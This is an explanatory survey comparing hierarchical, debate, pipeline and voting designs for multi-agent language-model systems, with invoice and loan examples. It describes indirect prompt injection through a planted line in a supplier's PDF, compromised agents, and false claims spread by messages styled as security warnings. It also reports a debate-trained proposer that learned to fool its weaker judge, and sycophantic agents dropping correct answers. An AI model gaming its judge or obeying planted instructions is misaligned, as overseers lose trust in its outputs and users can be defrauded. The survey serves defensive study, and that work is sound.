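# Hierarchical, debate, pipeline and voting architectures for multi-agent language-model systems: a safety comparison

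## Four ways to organise language models into a group

AI developers now use the term "multi-agent system" for two or more language models that exchange messages to complete a task. Developers assign each model a role, such as planner, programmer or reviewer, and write the software that passes text between them. They build these systems for research reports, programming, web browsing and office work. They use several models because the parts of a long job often suit different instructions and tools, and because they hope one model will catch another's mistakes. The designs have become standard products. Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) announces that five ready-made arrangements have reached version 1.0 in both Python and .NET, two widely used programming environments.

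Most systems use one of four arrangements, or a mixture. In a hierarchy, a manager delegates to workers; in a debate, a proposer and a critic argue before a judge; in a pipeline, agents work in a fixed sequence; and in a voting system, peers discuss and vote. Researchers have ranked such arrangements for safety several times, but the rankings contradict one another. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies test different faults and use the same terms for different designs.

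### Agents, topologies and aggregation rules

An agent is a language model with a role, instructions and usually tools, which acts in several steps. A tool is a function that the surrounding software runs when the model asks for it: searching a mailbox, say, or sending a payment. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the agent's loop in three short equations:

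α_t = π(h_t),  o_t = E(α_t),  h_{t+1} = h_t ⊕ (α_t, o_t)

The model applies its decision function π to the history h to choose an action α, usually a tool call. The environment E returns an observation o, and the software appends the action and the observation to the history before the next step. The history is therefore a single text containing everything the agent has read, including the user's request, search results and the contents of a stranger's PDF, and the model uses all of it to choose its next action.

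Under this definition, an agent that uses ten tools, or that rereads and corrects its own draft, is still one agent, because all its decisions come from a single loop. A system becomes multi-agent when it has a second loop with its own history. Information then usually passes between the agents only through messages.

Topology is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. In a star, all messages pass through one hub; in a chain, they pass along a fixed line; and in a mesh, agents message each other directly. With five agents, a star or a chain has four links and a full mesh has ten. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) also uses "topology" to cover which agent the system calls next. The two meanings are worth separating because systems with the same hub and links can set the order of calls differently. The program may fix the order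 in advance, or a model may choose the next agent each time one reports back.

The aggregation rule turns several outputs into one decision. It may be the manager's choice, a judge's ruling, the last agent's output or a vote.

### One invoice, four arrangements

Suppose a furniture supplier emails a company a PDF invoice for 40 chairs at €155 each, €6,200 in all. An employee tells the system to check the invoice against the company's records and pay it if they match. A single agent would open the PDF, look up the purchase order and the delivery note, compare all three and, if they match, send the money. That agent is given the whole task, reads a document from outside the company, has the power to pay and decides whether to do so. Each of the four arrangements divides these functions among several agents in a different way.

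When a manager (or orchestrator) and three workers handle the job, they usually form a star with the manager at the centre. The manager divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. One worker opens the PDF and reports the supplier, the amount and the bank account. Another looks up the order and the delivery. The manager compares the two reports, decides whether to pay, and instructs the third worker, the only one with access to the bank. The manager therefore decides without having seen the invoice, and the third worker may pay without having seen either the invoice or the employee's request.

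How much a worker can see depends on the software. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) start every worker in their star with an empty history, so it sees only the manager's instruction and anything else the manager copies in. Triedman and colleagues examined frameworks in which each agent can see part of the record of what the others have done. They also distinguish data, such as "The total is €6,200", from metadata, such as "The file would not open", which reports on how the work is going. The manager relies on metadata to choose which agent to call next, so a worker's status report can redirect the whole job even if it contains no figures from the invoice.

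Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building such systems, offers this arrangement under the name Magentic. Microsoft describes it as a manager agent that dynamically coordinates specialised agents. It is one of the five arrangements that reached version 1.0.

In a judged debate, two models argue opposite sides and a third rules. The proposer reads the invoice and the company's records and argues for payment. The critic reads the same documents and looks for reasons to refuse, such as a delivery note that lists only 30 chairs. They answer each other for a set number of rounds before the judge rules. All three know what the employee asked for. Neither debater can pay. If the judge approves the payment, either the judge makes it with its own tool or an ordinary program makes it after the ruling. The designer must decide whether the judge also reads the invoice PDF. A judge that reads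 only the debate is not directly exposed to text hidden in the invoice, though a debater may quote it, but that judge also can't check either side's quotations.

*Multi-Agent Debate*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework AgentScope, describes this design. Debaters argue from different perspectives, and a moderator evaluates the arguments and decides when they have reached a correct answer. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), on Microsoft's blog, describes a similar design in a deployed product. This is Critique, the default mode of the research agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot. One model plans, searches and drafts. A second model reviews the draft for weak sources, gaps and unsupported claims, then produces the improved report. No moderator decides between the two, so the critic's version stands. In the chairs example, the critic would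 correct the proposer's recommendation and send it straight on for payment.

In a fixed sequence, an extraction agent turns the PDF into a short record, a matching agent compares the record with the order, an approval agent writes yes or no, and a payment agent pays if the answer is yes. Only the extraction agent reads the supplier's document. Each later agent works from the previous agent's output and may never see the employee's original request. The last agent's output is the system's output, but the extraction agent determines what information from the document the later agents can consider. If the supplier noted on page two that the company has paid a €2,000 deposit and the extraction agent leaves the note out, the total still matches the order, the approval looks sound and the company overpays. In a cascade like this, an early error or judgment spreads through agents that accept it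 without checking.

In a pipeline, a document might go through a summarising agent, then a translating agent, then a quality-checking agent. In its guide to design patterns for agents, Microsoft (2025) stresses that the workflow, not the agents, determines which agent comes next. An approval agent with a question about a document may therefore have no way to send that question back to an earlier agent.

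In a group of peers that discuss and vote, four agents each receive the whole task: the request, the outsider's PDF and the records. Each forms a verdict, reads the others' verdicts, revises its own, and votes. A small program counts the votes and pays if the result is yes. No peer should have access to the bank, since one that could pay by itself would make the vote pointless. Discussion may correct one agent's mistake, but it may also produce conformity, where an agent changes its answer because others disagree and not because of better evidence.

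Microsoft's *Multi-Agent Debate*, a page in the documentation for its AutoGen software, gives a worked example. Four solver agents, arranged in a square so that each is connected to two neighbours, work on a school mathematics problem. Each answers three times, revising twice in the light of its neighbours' answers. An aggregator, which contains no language model, then takes the most common final answer. The page calls this majority voting, but the code accepts the most frequent answer even if fewer than half of the solvers gave it. The code also has no rule for ties, so if the solvers split two against two, the winner depends on the order in which Python lists the answers. This does little harm in a classroom exercise but would be a poor way to decide whether to pay €6,200.

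Real systems often combine the patterns. In a reference architecture from Google Cloud, a coordinator agent calls subagents, some of which work in sequence and some in a refinement loop. This system could be classified as a star based on its top level, or as a chain based on the path a document takes through the lower level.

### One label, several designs

A developer can change the topology without changing the aggregation rule, and vice versa. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) holds the discussion fixed and compares seven decision rules, including majority voting and unanimity. In the chairs example, suppose three of the four peers favour payment and one objects. The company pays under a majority rule but not under unanimity, even though every message before the decision is identical.

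Names tend to obscure how a group reaches its answer. The pages from Microsoft and AgentScope have the same title, and both describe solver agents and an aggregator. But Microsoft's system is a vote, because its aggregator counts answers, while AgentScope's is a judged debate, because its aggregator weighs arguments and decides.

The systems and categories in research papers do not always match these four types either. In the mesh that Hagag and colleagues built, any peer can hand work to any other, and no vote takes place. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, sort systems into linear, flat and hierarchical, and class judged debate as hierarchical. They sketch a hierarchy as A → (B ↔ C), with B and C talking to each other below A. But their formal definition is a tree without cycles, which excludes the exchange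 between B and C, and so excludes two debaters who answer each other.

"Flat" is probably the term used most inconsistently. Huang and colleagues use it for systems in which agents communicate only as equals, in both directions. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use it for a line of planner, worker, verifier and decision agent, with one extra route that carries evidence directly to the decision agent. Results for flat systems in one paper are therefore very little evidence about flat systems in the other.

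The table below sorts the labels by the design behind them.

| Label | Study | Who exchanges messages | Nearest of the four | How the system reaches a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Huang and colleagues | Each agent passes work one way to the next | Fixed sequence | Last agent's output |
| Sequential | Zhou and colleagues | Planner, worker, verifier and decision agent in a line | Fixed sequence | Decision agent's output |
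| Chain | Hagag and colleagues | Each agent receives the previous agent's output | Fixed sequence | Last agent's output |
| Flat | Zhou and colleagues | The same line, plus a direct route for evidence | Fixed sequence with a bypass | Decision agent's output |
| Flat | Huang and colleagues | All agents, in both directions | Peer discussion without a vote | Output of one designated agent |
| Mesh | Hagag and colleagues | Any peer can delegate to any other | Peers without a vote | No vote and no agent in overall control |
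| Decentralised | Kim and colleagues | All agents, in rounds of debate | Peer discussion | Consensus |
| Independent | Kim and colleagues | Each agent reports to an aggregator only | None of the four | Aggregator joins the outputs together |
| Star | Hagag and colleagues | Manager and each worker | Manager and workers | Manager's choice |
| Centralised | Kim and colleagues | Manager and each worker | Manager and workers | Manager's choice |
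| Hierarchical | Zhou and colleagues | Supervisor and worker | Manager and workers | Supervisor's choice |
| Hierarchical | Huang and colleagues | A higher-level agent, and agents below it that may also talk to each other | Manager and workers, or judged debate | Judge's ruling or a critic's output |
| Hybrid | Kim and colleagues | Manager and workers, with some messages between workers | Manager and workers, with peer discussion | Manager's choice |

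In the independent arrangement, an aggregator places the agents' answers side by side without comparing them. Kim and colleagues left out voting on purpose, so that any gain over a single agent comes from parallel work and not from error correction.

### Five things that can go wrong

A faulty agent is one that makes errors in its task, by accident or by design. It might accidentally misread a digit in the bank account or overlook the deposit on page two. Huang and colleagues use the term for both clumsy and malicious agents, and they produce the errors themselves by rewriting an agent's instructions or altering its messages. Their experiments therefore use planted errors to imitate honest mistakes, and these may be more regular or better hidden than the mistakes a model makes on its own.

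A message can be lost, delayed or cut short even when every agent does its job properly. Suppose the agent that checks the records writes that the order matches but that ten chairs have not come, and the second half is lost. The approval agent then receives a true, grammatical sentence that does not mention the missing chairs. Zhou and colleagues point to this as a particular weakness of agents that write to each other in ordinary language, because the receiver can process what is left and carry on with no error signal. It is much harder for software to detect a missing clause in a paragraph than an empty field in a form.

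Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in outside content, such as a page, file or message, that an agent reads while working. The supplier's PDF might include a line, written for any language model that opens it, saying that the accounts department has already approved the payment. The employee is then the victim, and the agents were working properly beforehand. Triedman and colleagues distinguish planted text that steers the agent reading it from planted text that works through the reports agents send each other, so that a manager mistakes the attacker's instruction for a request from a trusted worker. In both cases the attacker only needs to put a document where the system will read it.

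A compromised agent is already inside the system and serves an attacker's goal. For example, the company might rent its matching agent from another firm, and that agent might approve every invoice from one supplier. A compromised agent differs from a merely faulty one because its errors all favour the attacker. It can also argue for those errors if the design lets other agents read its arguments. Injection and compromise differ in timing, since a successful injection turns a sound agent into a compromised one, at least for the rest of the job. An experiment that begins with a compromised agent doesn't measure how hard it was for the attacker to compromise it.

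Another risk is misuse, where the system's own user makes a harmful request. For example, an employee might ask the system to pay for chairs nobody ordered and send the money to an account he controls. The result is theft even if every agent works correctly and every message arrives. Hagag and colleagues study this kind of attacker, who writes the request but cannot change the models or the software around them.

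A design choice that helps with one fault can make another worse. If every agent receives the whole request, any of them has a chance to refuse the dishonest employee, but if they all receive the PDF too, the planted line reaches all of them. A payment worker that receives little context is out of the supplier's direct reach, but it also cannot detect that the payment makes no sense. The safest arrangement therefore depends on which fault it has to guard against.

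### Measuring an attack

When there is an attacker, researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker's goal is reached. If 12 of 100 doctored invoices end in a payment to the attacker, the rate is 12%. The rate depends heavily on how success is defined. Hagag and colleagues sort each attempt into one of four outcomes: the system refuses while planning, an agent refuses after receiving its subtask, the system takes some harmful steps but does not finish, or it completes the harmful task. Only a completed task counts as full success. The rate can therefore be low even if, in a fair number of runs, an agent set up the fraudulent payee, for example, but failed to send the money.

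Honest errors and lost messages involve no attacker, so they have no attack success rate. Researchers instead introduce the fault and measure how far accuracy falls. A ten-point fall in accuracy and a 10% attack success rate are different quantities, so ranking them together would be a mistake.

An attack success rate means little without the system's accuracy on ordinary tasks. A system that refuses every invoice has an attack success rate of zero, but it also pays no legitimate invoices. The same is true of agents that cannot operate the bank's website. Hagag and colleagues therefore run harmless tasks through the same arrangements as the harmful ones. If two designs pay legitimate invoices about equally well and one pays far more fraudulent ones, a general lack of ability is much less likely to explain the difference.

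## Sequential chains: credit decisions and the order of the agents

### The arithmetic of a chain

A fixed sequence succeeds only if every stage gets its part right. If five agents each do so 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the chain succeeds about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that even at 99% reliability per step, the chance of a flawless run falls below one half at 69 steps.

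The chain succeeds more often when agents check the work they receive. If each agent catches and repairs half of the errors in that work, each of the first four stages leaves an error behind only 2.5% of the time. No agent checks the fifth stage's work, so the chain succeeds with probability 0.975⁴ × 0.95, or about 86%.

Both figures assume that the stages succeed or fail independently. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a counterexample with two steps that each succeed half the time. If the steps are independent, both succeed a quarter of the time, but if a single coin flip settles both, they both succeed half the time. Five agents running on the same model may be closer to the second case, since if one copy misreads a blurred digit, the others probably will too. If each stage is right 95% of the time overall, the chance that all five are right can be anywhere from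 75% (errors never coincide) to 95% (they always do), so 77% is near the pessimistic end. But agents that share their mistakes are also poor at catching each other's, which undermines the 86% figure.

An agent measured as "95% reliable" on clean input may be less reliable on faulty input. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) reports on a pipeline in which a later stage adjudicates between a scientific paper's reviewers and its authors. That stage had a weighted error rate of 31.41% after clean upstream work and 47.45% after imperfect work. But only 15.73% of its errors occurred after imperfect work, so most of them were not caused by earlier stages.

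The assumption that each stage catches half of the errors is probably the weakest part of the calculation. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) replaces it with four rates: the share of errors a checker catches (c), the share of those it repairs (r), the share of correct steps it wrongly flags (f), and the share of those it then spoils (b). A stage with reliability p becomes one with reliability

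p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

The check helps only if it repairs more errors than it introduces, which requires (1 − p)cr > pfb. At 95% reliability, correct steps outnumber errors 19 to one, so a checker that repairs half of all errors still does net harm if it spoils more than about 2.6% of correct work. Measured repair rates are much lower than half. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports detection rates of 1.3% to 21% in multi-stage pipelines, and more than half of the revisions on non-trivial problems were wrong. With 21% detection and half of the repairs successful, the five-stage chain would be 79% reliable, assuming the checkers spoil no correct work.

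### Four roles in 24 orders

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, found that the order of the agents makes a large difference in credit decisions. The multiplication above can't capture this effect, because it gives the same result in any order. They built 5,760 synthetic loan applications by combining 12 names (chosen to signal ethnicity), five credit scores, four visa statuses, three incomes, four ages and two loan sizes. Four agents assessed each application. The Consumer Advocate stressed access to credit and the borrower's welfare, the Data Scientist stressed the numbers, the Regulator stressed fair-lending rules, and the Risk Manager stressed possible losses.

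In the chain, each agent read the application and everything the earlier agents had written, and the last agent made the binding decision. These agents had more information than those in the invoice pipeline, where only the first agent saw the original document. In the parallel arrangement, four agents worked separately and a fifth, the judge, read their outputs and made the decision. Bajaj and colleagues call this parallel voting, although no votes are counted. They did not plant errors or simulate an attacker, and they kept the model and role instructions the same within each set of runs.

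The paper names four open models, all from 2024, but gives results for only three: Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion and Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion. It tests the two Llama models on all 24 possible orders of the agents, but Qwen on only eight.

The size of the order effect depends on which part of the paper one reads.

| Model | Orders run | Approval rates as first given in the main text | Approval rates in the appendix |
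|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 24 | 67% to above 95% | 36.4% to 95.4%, a range of 59 points |
| Llama 70B | 24 | A range of 14 points (for "70B-parameter models") | 71.5% to 93.2%, a range of 21.7 points |
| Qwen 72B | 8 | No separate figure | 71.5% to 93.0%, a range given as 21.2 points |

The main text cites the appendix's larger ranges a few sentences after its first figures, without reconciling the two sets. One caption in the appendix also puts the top of the 3B range at 97.8%. The heat maps there show approval rates at every position in the chain, so some of these numbers may be intermediate recommendations and not final decisions, but Bajaj and colleagues don't say so. For the 70B model, the gap between the most and least lenient orders is about 800 applications by the smaller figure and 1,250 by the larger. Either is a big effect, given that only the order of the agents changed.

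As one might expect, approval rates were lowest when the Risk Manager went first and highest when the Data Scientist did. In the appendix, the small model was also stricter when the Regulator went first and more lenient when the Consumer Advocate did. Risk Managers later in the chain also denied 23% more applications when an earlier agent hedged, for instance by calling a risk "slightly elevated but acceptable", than when it described the same data neutrally.

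In the large models, the agents in a chain agreed with each other more than 99.9% of the time, and "error correction" was below 0.1%. The 3B model had about 90% agreement and 20% error correction. Bajaj and colleagues take this as evidence of cascades.

Agreement alone is weak evidence of error. Four copies of one capable model, all reading the same application, might agree almost every time without seeing each other's work. The paper does not report how often the separate agents in the parallel arrangement agreed, which would be the natural comparison. It also gives no figures for a single agent and never defines error correction. The low correction rate adds little to the high agreement rate, because an agent can't correct another agent without disagreeing with it.

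The order effect is better evidence. If the appendix's figures are final decisions, the 70B model's strictest and most lenient agent orders gave opposite answers on at least 21.7% of applications. Under any standard that gives each application one right answer, the worse of those two orders was therefore wrong on at least about 11% of applications. The later agents almost never objected.

The parallel arrangement failed differently. With the 3B model as judge, it approved 98.3% of applicants, including about 95% of those with low credit scores and all of the rest. It would do well on a fairness test that compares approval rates between ethnic groups, but it would be useless to a lender. In a chain, the same model approved an average of 73% of low-credit applicants and 88% of high-credit applicants. With the 70B model, the parallel system approved 81.7% of applicants overall, and the approval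 rate rose with credit score from 75% to 90%.

Bajaj and colleagues blame the small judge, which they think defaults to approval when the four agents disagree. That is plausible, but without the four agents' own approval rates it is hard to tell whether the leniency comes from the judge or the agents. They also write that parallel voting removes the order effect entirely, but they ran only one parallel condition per model, so they did not test whether a judge would decide differently if it read the four reports in another order.

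### Topology, scale and alignment

The paper's central claim is that topology, not model scale or alignment (training or instructing a model to behave as intended), determines safety, but its own results don't support the part about scale. The same parallel design approved nearly everyone with a 3B model and distinguished between good and bad risks with a 70B one, a difference the paper attributes to "insufficient model capacity". The paper also states that the order effect strengthens with scale, but in both sets of figures the range shrinks by at least half from the small Llama to the large one. Agreement rose with scale. Larger models therefore seem to make a chain less sensitive to order and less likely to reverse its first judgment.

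The experiments never varied the agents' alignment, since the role instructions stayed fixed. They show that order matters for agents with these instructions, but they don't rule out that better instructions or training would help. Order could hardly matter if all four agents had identical instructions. It matters here because a cautious agent and a permissive one each influence the agents that come after them, so the effect depends on both the roles and the topology.

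Order also had a large effect in a study of other tasks, but there the last position mattered most. *Everyone Contributes!* (2025) tested three small models in all six orders on questions with known answers. When each model had only a partial view of the earlier work, accuracy ranged from 48% to 78% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and from 66% to 95% on school mathematics problems. Both orders that ended with the smallest model did badly, while the other four all scored at least 74% on MMLU and 91% on the mathematics problems.

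In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) found that an early influence weakened as it passed along a chain of agents. They gave three-agent chains of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the evidence on 32 Taiwanese politicians facing recall votes, and asked each agent whether the politician should be recalled. Only the first agent also saw ten slanted social-media comments. On a scale from −1 to +1, the comments shifted the first agent's verdict by 0.171, the second's by 0.105 and the third's by 0.078, so the shift was 54% smaller at the third agent than at the first.

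Each agent had the full official evidence, and some moved back toward what it implied. Agents copied the previous verdict 76% of the time when it came from the same model and 53% when it came from a different one. When the first agent passed on its verdict without its written reasons, the later agents drifted by only 0.021 from the verdicts they reached on the evidence alone, compared with 0.097 when they received the full message. Hsu and colleagues compared each chain with an identical one without the injected comments and found that the order of the agents made no difference to the shift those comments caused. Order did affect how far the verdicts were from each model's own reading of the evidence. They attribute this difference to the ordinary effects of passing judgments along.

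*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) provides much broader evidence on how model scale affects herding, from 13 models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents took turns recommending unfamiliar songs, in some runs after seeing how many earlier agents had recommended each one. More capable models followed the crowd less, with a rank correlation of −0.85 between a model's capability score and its departure from independent judgment when popular songs headed the list. But greater capability did not reliably bring choices back toward independent taste. In a comparable experiment with people, choices drifted back in 15 of 16 runs, while in the model populations the average change was close to zero when popular songs came first. The agents saw only counts, never each other's arguments, so the results apply only loosely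 to chains of written reports, but they are still evidence against the idea that bigger models generally herd more.

### How a false claim spreads

Bajaj and colleagues follow judgments that may or may not be wrong. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, follow a single claim known to be false, and model its spread much as epidemiologists model an infection. Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i relies on the false claim in round t. Then

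s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ)s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t))[1 − ∏_j(1 − βs_j(t))]

Here δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim between rounds, and β is the chance that an agent relying on the claim passes it on. The product is taken over every agent j whose messages agent i reads, and gives the probability that none of them passes the claim on. If β is 0.6, an agent that reads messages from one agent relying on the claim has a 60% chance of adopting it. If it reads messages from two such agents, the chance is 1 − 0.4², or 84%.

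While few agents have adopted the claim, the model predicts that the number of adopters will grow if βρ(A) > δ. The matrix A records which agents read which others. Its spectral radius, ρ(A), is roughly the factor by which influence multiplies as it circulates. This is 4 for a full mesh of five agents and 2 for a star in which a hub and four workers read each other. It is zero for a one-way chain, because nothing circulates. If the threshold were used as a safety test, every one-way chain would therefore pass, however gullible its agents.

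Yet false claims spread very well through chains. The threshold describes growth through feedback, but a claim can travel from the first agent to the last without feedback. Xie and colleagues fitted β at 0.92 for a five-agent chain. At that value, a claim survives all four handoffs about 72% of the time, even if each agent gets only one chance to adopt it. The full formula, which gives agents a new chance every round, handles chains well enough, but the threshold shortcut does not. Xie and colleagues call the shortcut a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

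The fitted values also deserve some caution. To obtain them, Xie and colleagues planted a meaningless codeword and counted an agent as infected if its output contained that codeword, which measures whether agents copy a claim rather than whether they believe it. Their fits to real attack records also gave very different values of β for two chain systems, 0.985 and 0.593, so topology alone does not determine β.

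A single β per contact may be too simple. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) asked agents running on a small Mistral model whether to share political posts. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but when 20 of 100 had, it did so with a probability between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. The simplification matters less in a chain where each agent reads only its predecessor than in a mesh.

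Xie and colleagues tested how a meaningful error spreads by putting an outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's standing instructions. They did this in six software frameworks and report the results by framework, not by language model. In the two chains, the error advanced one agent at a time, so the share of agents relying on it rose in steps. It eventually reached all four agents in MetaGPT and an average of 89.2% in LangChain, although both chains ended with a reviewer. In stars, the share jumped once the hub had adopted the error, and in meshes nearly every agent had it within three steps. The first agent's adoption of the notice is unsurprising, because agents are supposed to follow their standing instructions, but later agents adopted it without having it in theirs.

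These figures are shares of agents that repeat an error, so they are not comparable with the 23.7% performance loss that Huang and colleagues measured in linear systems, or with the results Hagag and colleagues got when they gave chains harmful coding requests.

Xie and colleagues then simulated an outside attacker who could insert one message. A bare false claim corrupted the final output in 0% to 3.3% of LangChain runs and 5% to 46.7% of MetaGPT runs, depending on the task. When the same kind of claim looked like an official requirement or a security warning, the ranges rose to 85% to 100% for LangChain and 76.7% to 100% for MetaGPT. The attack works because agents accept apparent authority in another agent's message without checking where it came from.

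### Checking claims between agents

Xie and colleagues propose putting a checking program between the agents without changing the topology. The program splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It lets through claims that follow from the record. If a claim contradicts the record, the program returns the message to the sender with the conflicting evidence. In the fastest mode, claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts go forward with a warning label. In the strictest mode, a language model first checks all such claims against a store of reference facts. An intermediate mode does this only for agents in influential positions.

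Averaged over three frameworks and three kinds of attack, the final output was free of the planted claim in 89% of runs in the fastest mode, 93% in the intermediate mode and 94% in the strictest. When each agent instead reviewed its own message before sending it, the figure was 32%. Some individual results were well below these averages, including 58.3% for the fastest mode in one framework with a star structure. In MetaGPT, the only chain in this test, the fastest mode kept the output free of the claim in 85% to 100% of runs.

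With the checks, each clean and usable result took about 21,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) in the fastest mode and 58,000 in the strictest, compared with 13,000 with self-review. The checks did little unless they could block messages. When Xie and colleagues left the detection running but removed the power to hold messages back, only 3.1% of runs stayed clean, compared with 2.2% with no defence.

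The attacker in these tests did not adapt to the defence, and the program had a store of facts that Xie and colleagues had built themselves. A lender could use such a program to catch an agent that misstates an applicant's income. The program would help much less if the first agent called the applicant too risky and the other three agreed, because no reference fact contradicts that opinion.

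## Proposer, critic and judge: what debate corrects and what misleads it

In the credit-decision chains, later agents almost never objected to an earlier agent's judgment. Judged debate makes objecting one agent's job. The proposer gives an answer, the critic objects, the proposer replies, and the judge rules. With the invoice for 40 chairs, the proposer might recommend payment, the critic might point out that the delivery note lists only 30 chairs, and the proposer might reply that the other ten came a day later under a second note. The judge must then decide whether the second note exists, which it can easily check if it has access to the company's records but must otherwise guess.

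### What the judge adds

Suppose the proposer is right about 80 invoices in 100. The critic objects to 70% of the wrong answers (14 of 20) and 10% of the right ones (8 of 80). When the judge upholds an objection, the system reverses the answer, so a wrong answer becomes right and a right one becomes wrong. If the judge rules correctly on a share j of the objections, the percentage of invoices the system gets right is

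80 + 14j − 8(1 − j) = 72 + 22j

If the judge rules correctly on 75% of objections, debate raises accuracy to 88.5%. Accuracy is 83% if the judge is right on 50% of them, and 77.5%, which is worse than with no debate, if the judge is right on 25%. Debate improves accuracy only when the judge is right on more than about 36% of objections.

Even a judge that decides by coin toss would improve on the proposer, because 14 of the 22 objections are sound. But accepting every objection without a judge would get 86% of answers right, so this judge is worth having only if it rules correctly on more than about 64% of objections.

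Accuracy also depends on how selectively the critic objects. If it objected to every answer, the judge would in effect decide every case, and accuracy with the 75% judge would fall to 75%. The example's estimate is also optimistic because it assumes that a reversal always fixes a wrong answer. That is true for a yes-or-no question such as whether to pay, but if the answer is an amount, a sound objection shows that the figure is wrong without showing what it should be. If the system then found the right figure only half the time, accuracy with the 75% judge would be about 83%.

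### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this arrangement on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles. A stronger model proposed an answer, a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. No faults were planted, so the wrong answers were the proposer's own. For comparison, the judge also assessed answers after reading only the proposer's defense. The judge was scored by macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly.

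The critic helped in three of five pairings. The gain was 14.0 points when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15.7 when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6. It was also 14.0 points when a smaller Qwen model judged a large one, but only 7.3 when the judge had a simpler prompt. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong answers. There was no significant gain when gpt-oss-20B judged gpt-oss-120B or when the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judged a 35-billion-parameter model.

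Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims. The gpt-oss judge failed the second condition badly. Among its correct verdicts, it had done its own checking in 67% to 82% without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The critic seems to have replaced the judge's own checking. Both conditions failed together in the two pairings without a gain, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The three successful pairings also had the most capable models, which might explain part of the difference.

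The proposer's reply added almost nothing. In the pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without further rounds 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found an exception when the judge was very weak. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to play both proposer and critic on mathematics problems, rewarding it for convincing a fixed, weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A reply gave no advantage with the normal judge. When they switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than 50 words, adding a reply kept the judge's verdicts accurate for longer.

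In the same experiment, a proposer trained without a critic learned to fool the judge, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the proposer's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%.

Results are less encouraging when each debater must defend an assigned side. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about unfamiliar science and technology, only one of which was true. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among model judges without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not statistically significant. Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

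The title's contrast between people and models is somewhat unfair to the models. Most of them were far more accurate than the human judges before the debate, so their accuracy had less room to rise and more room to fall. Gemma's drop in accuracy as a judge is still a serious warning, because after seeing both sides it got questions wrong that it had often answered correctly on its own.

### Agreement without good reason

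A debate can also fail because its members agree too easily. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) calls this sycophancy and defines it as agreeing excessively with another agent, putting harmony ahead of one's assigned job. A sycophantic debater drops a correct answer to match a wrong one, and a sycophantic judge repeats a confident or polished answer without assessing it.

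Their main measure, the disagreement collapse rate, covers questions on which the agents disagree at first and at least one of them is right. It is the share of those questions on which the system fails to reach correct agreement. If 100 questions start this way and 38 end in correct agreement, the rate is 62%.

Yao and colleagues ran debates with Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. They planted no errors. In one version the debaters were peers with no judge, and in the other Qwen was always the judge. The table gives the results for two debaters, with the collapse rate in brackets.

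| Test | Debaters | Best single agent | Debate without a judge | Debate with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Two Qwen | 66.5% | 66.6% (62.7%) | 71.1% (45.8%) |
| MMLU-Pro | Two Llama | 62.9% | 62.0% (62.1%) | 65.6% (36.8%) |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen and Llama | 66.5% | 65.8% (55.3%) | 72.3% (41.6%) |
| CommonsenseQA | Two Qwen | 85.5% | 83.6% (81.7%) | 86.7% (41.3%) |
| CommonsenseQA | Two Llama | 85.0% | 83.7% (86.4%) | 85.3% (41.2%) |
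| CommonsenseQA | Qwen and Llama | 85.5% | 81.0% (80.4%) | 86.5% (35.5%) |

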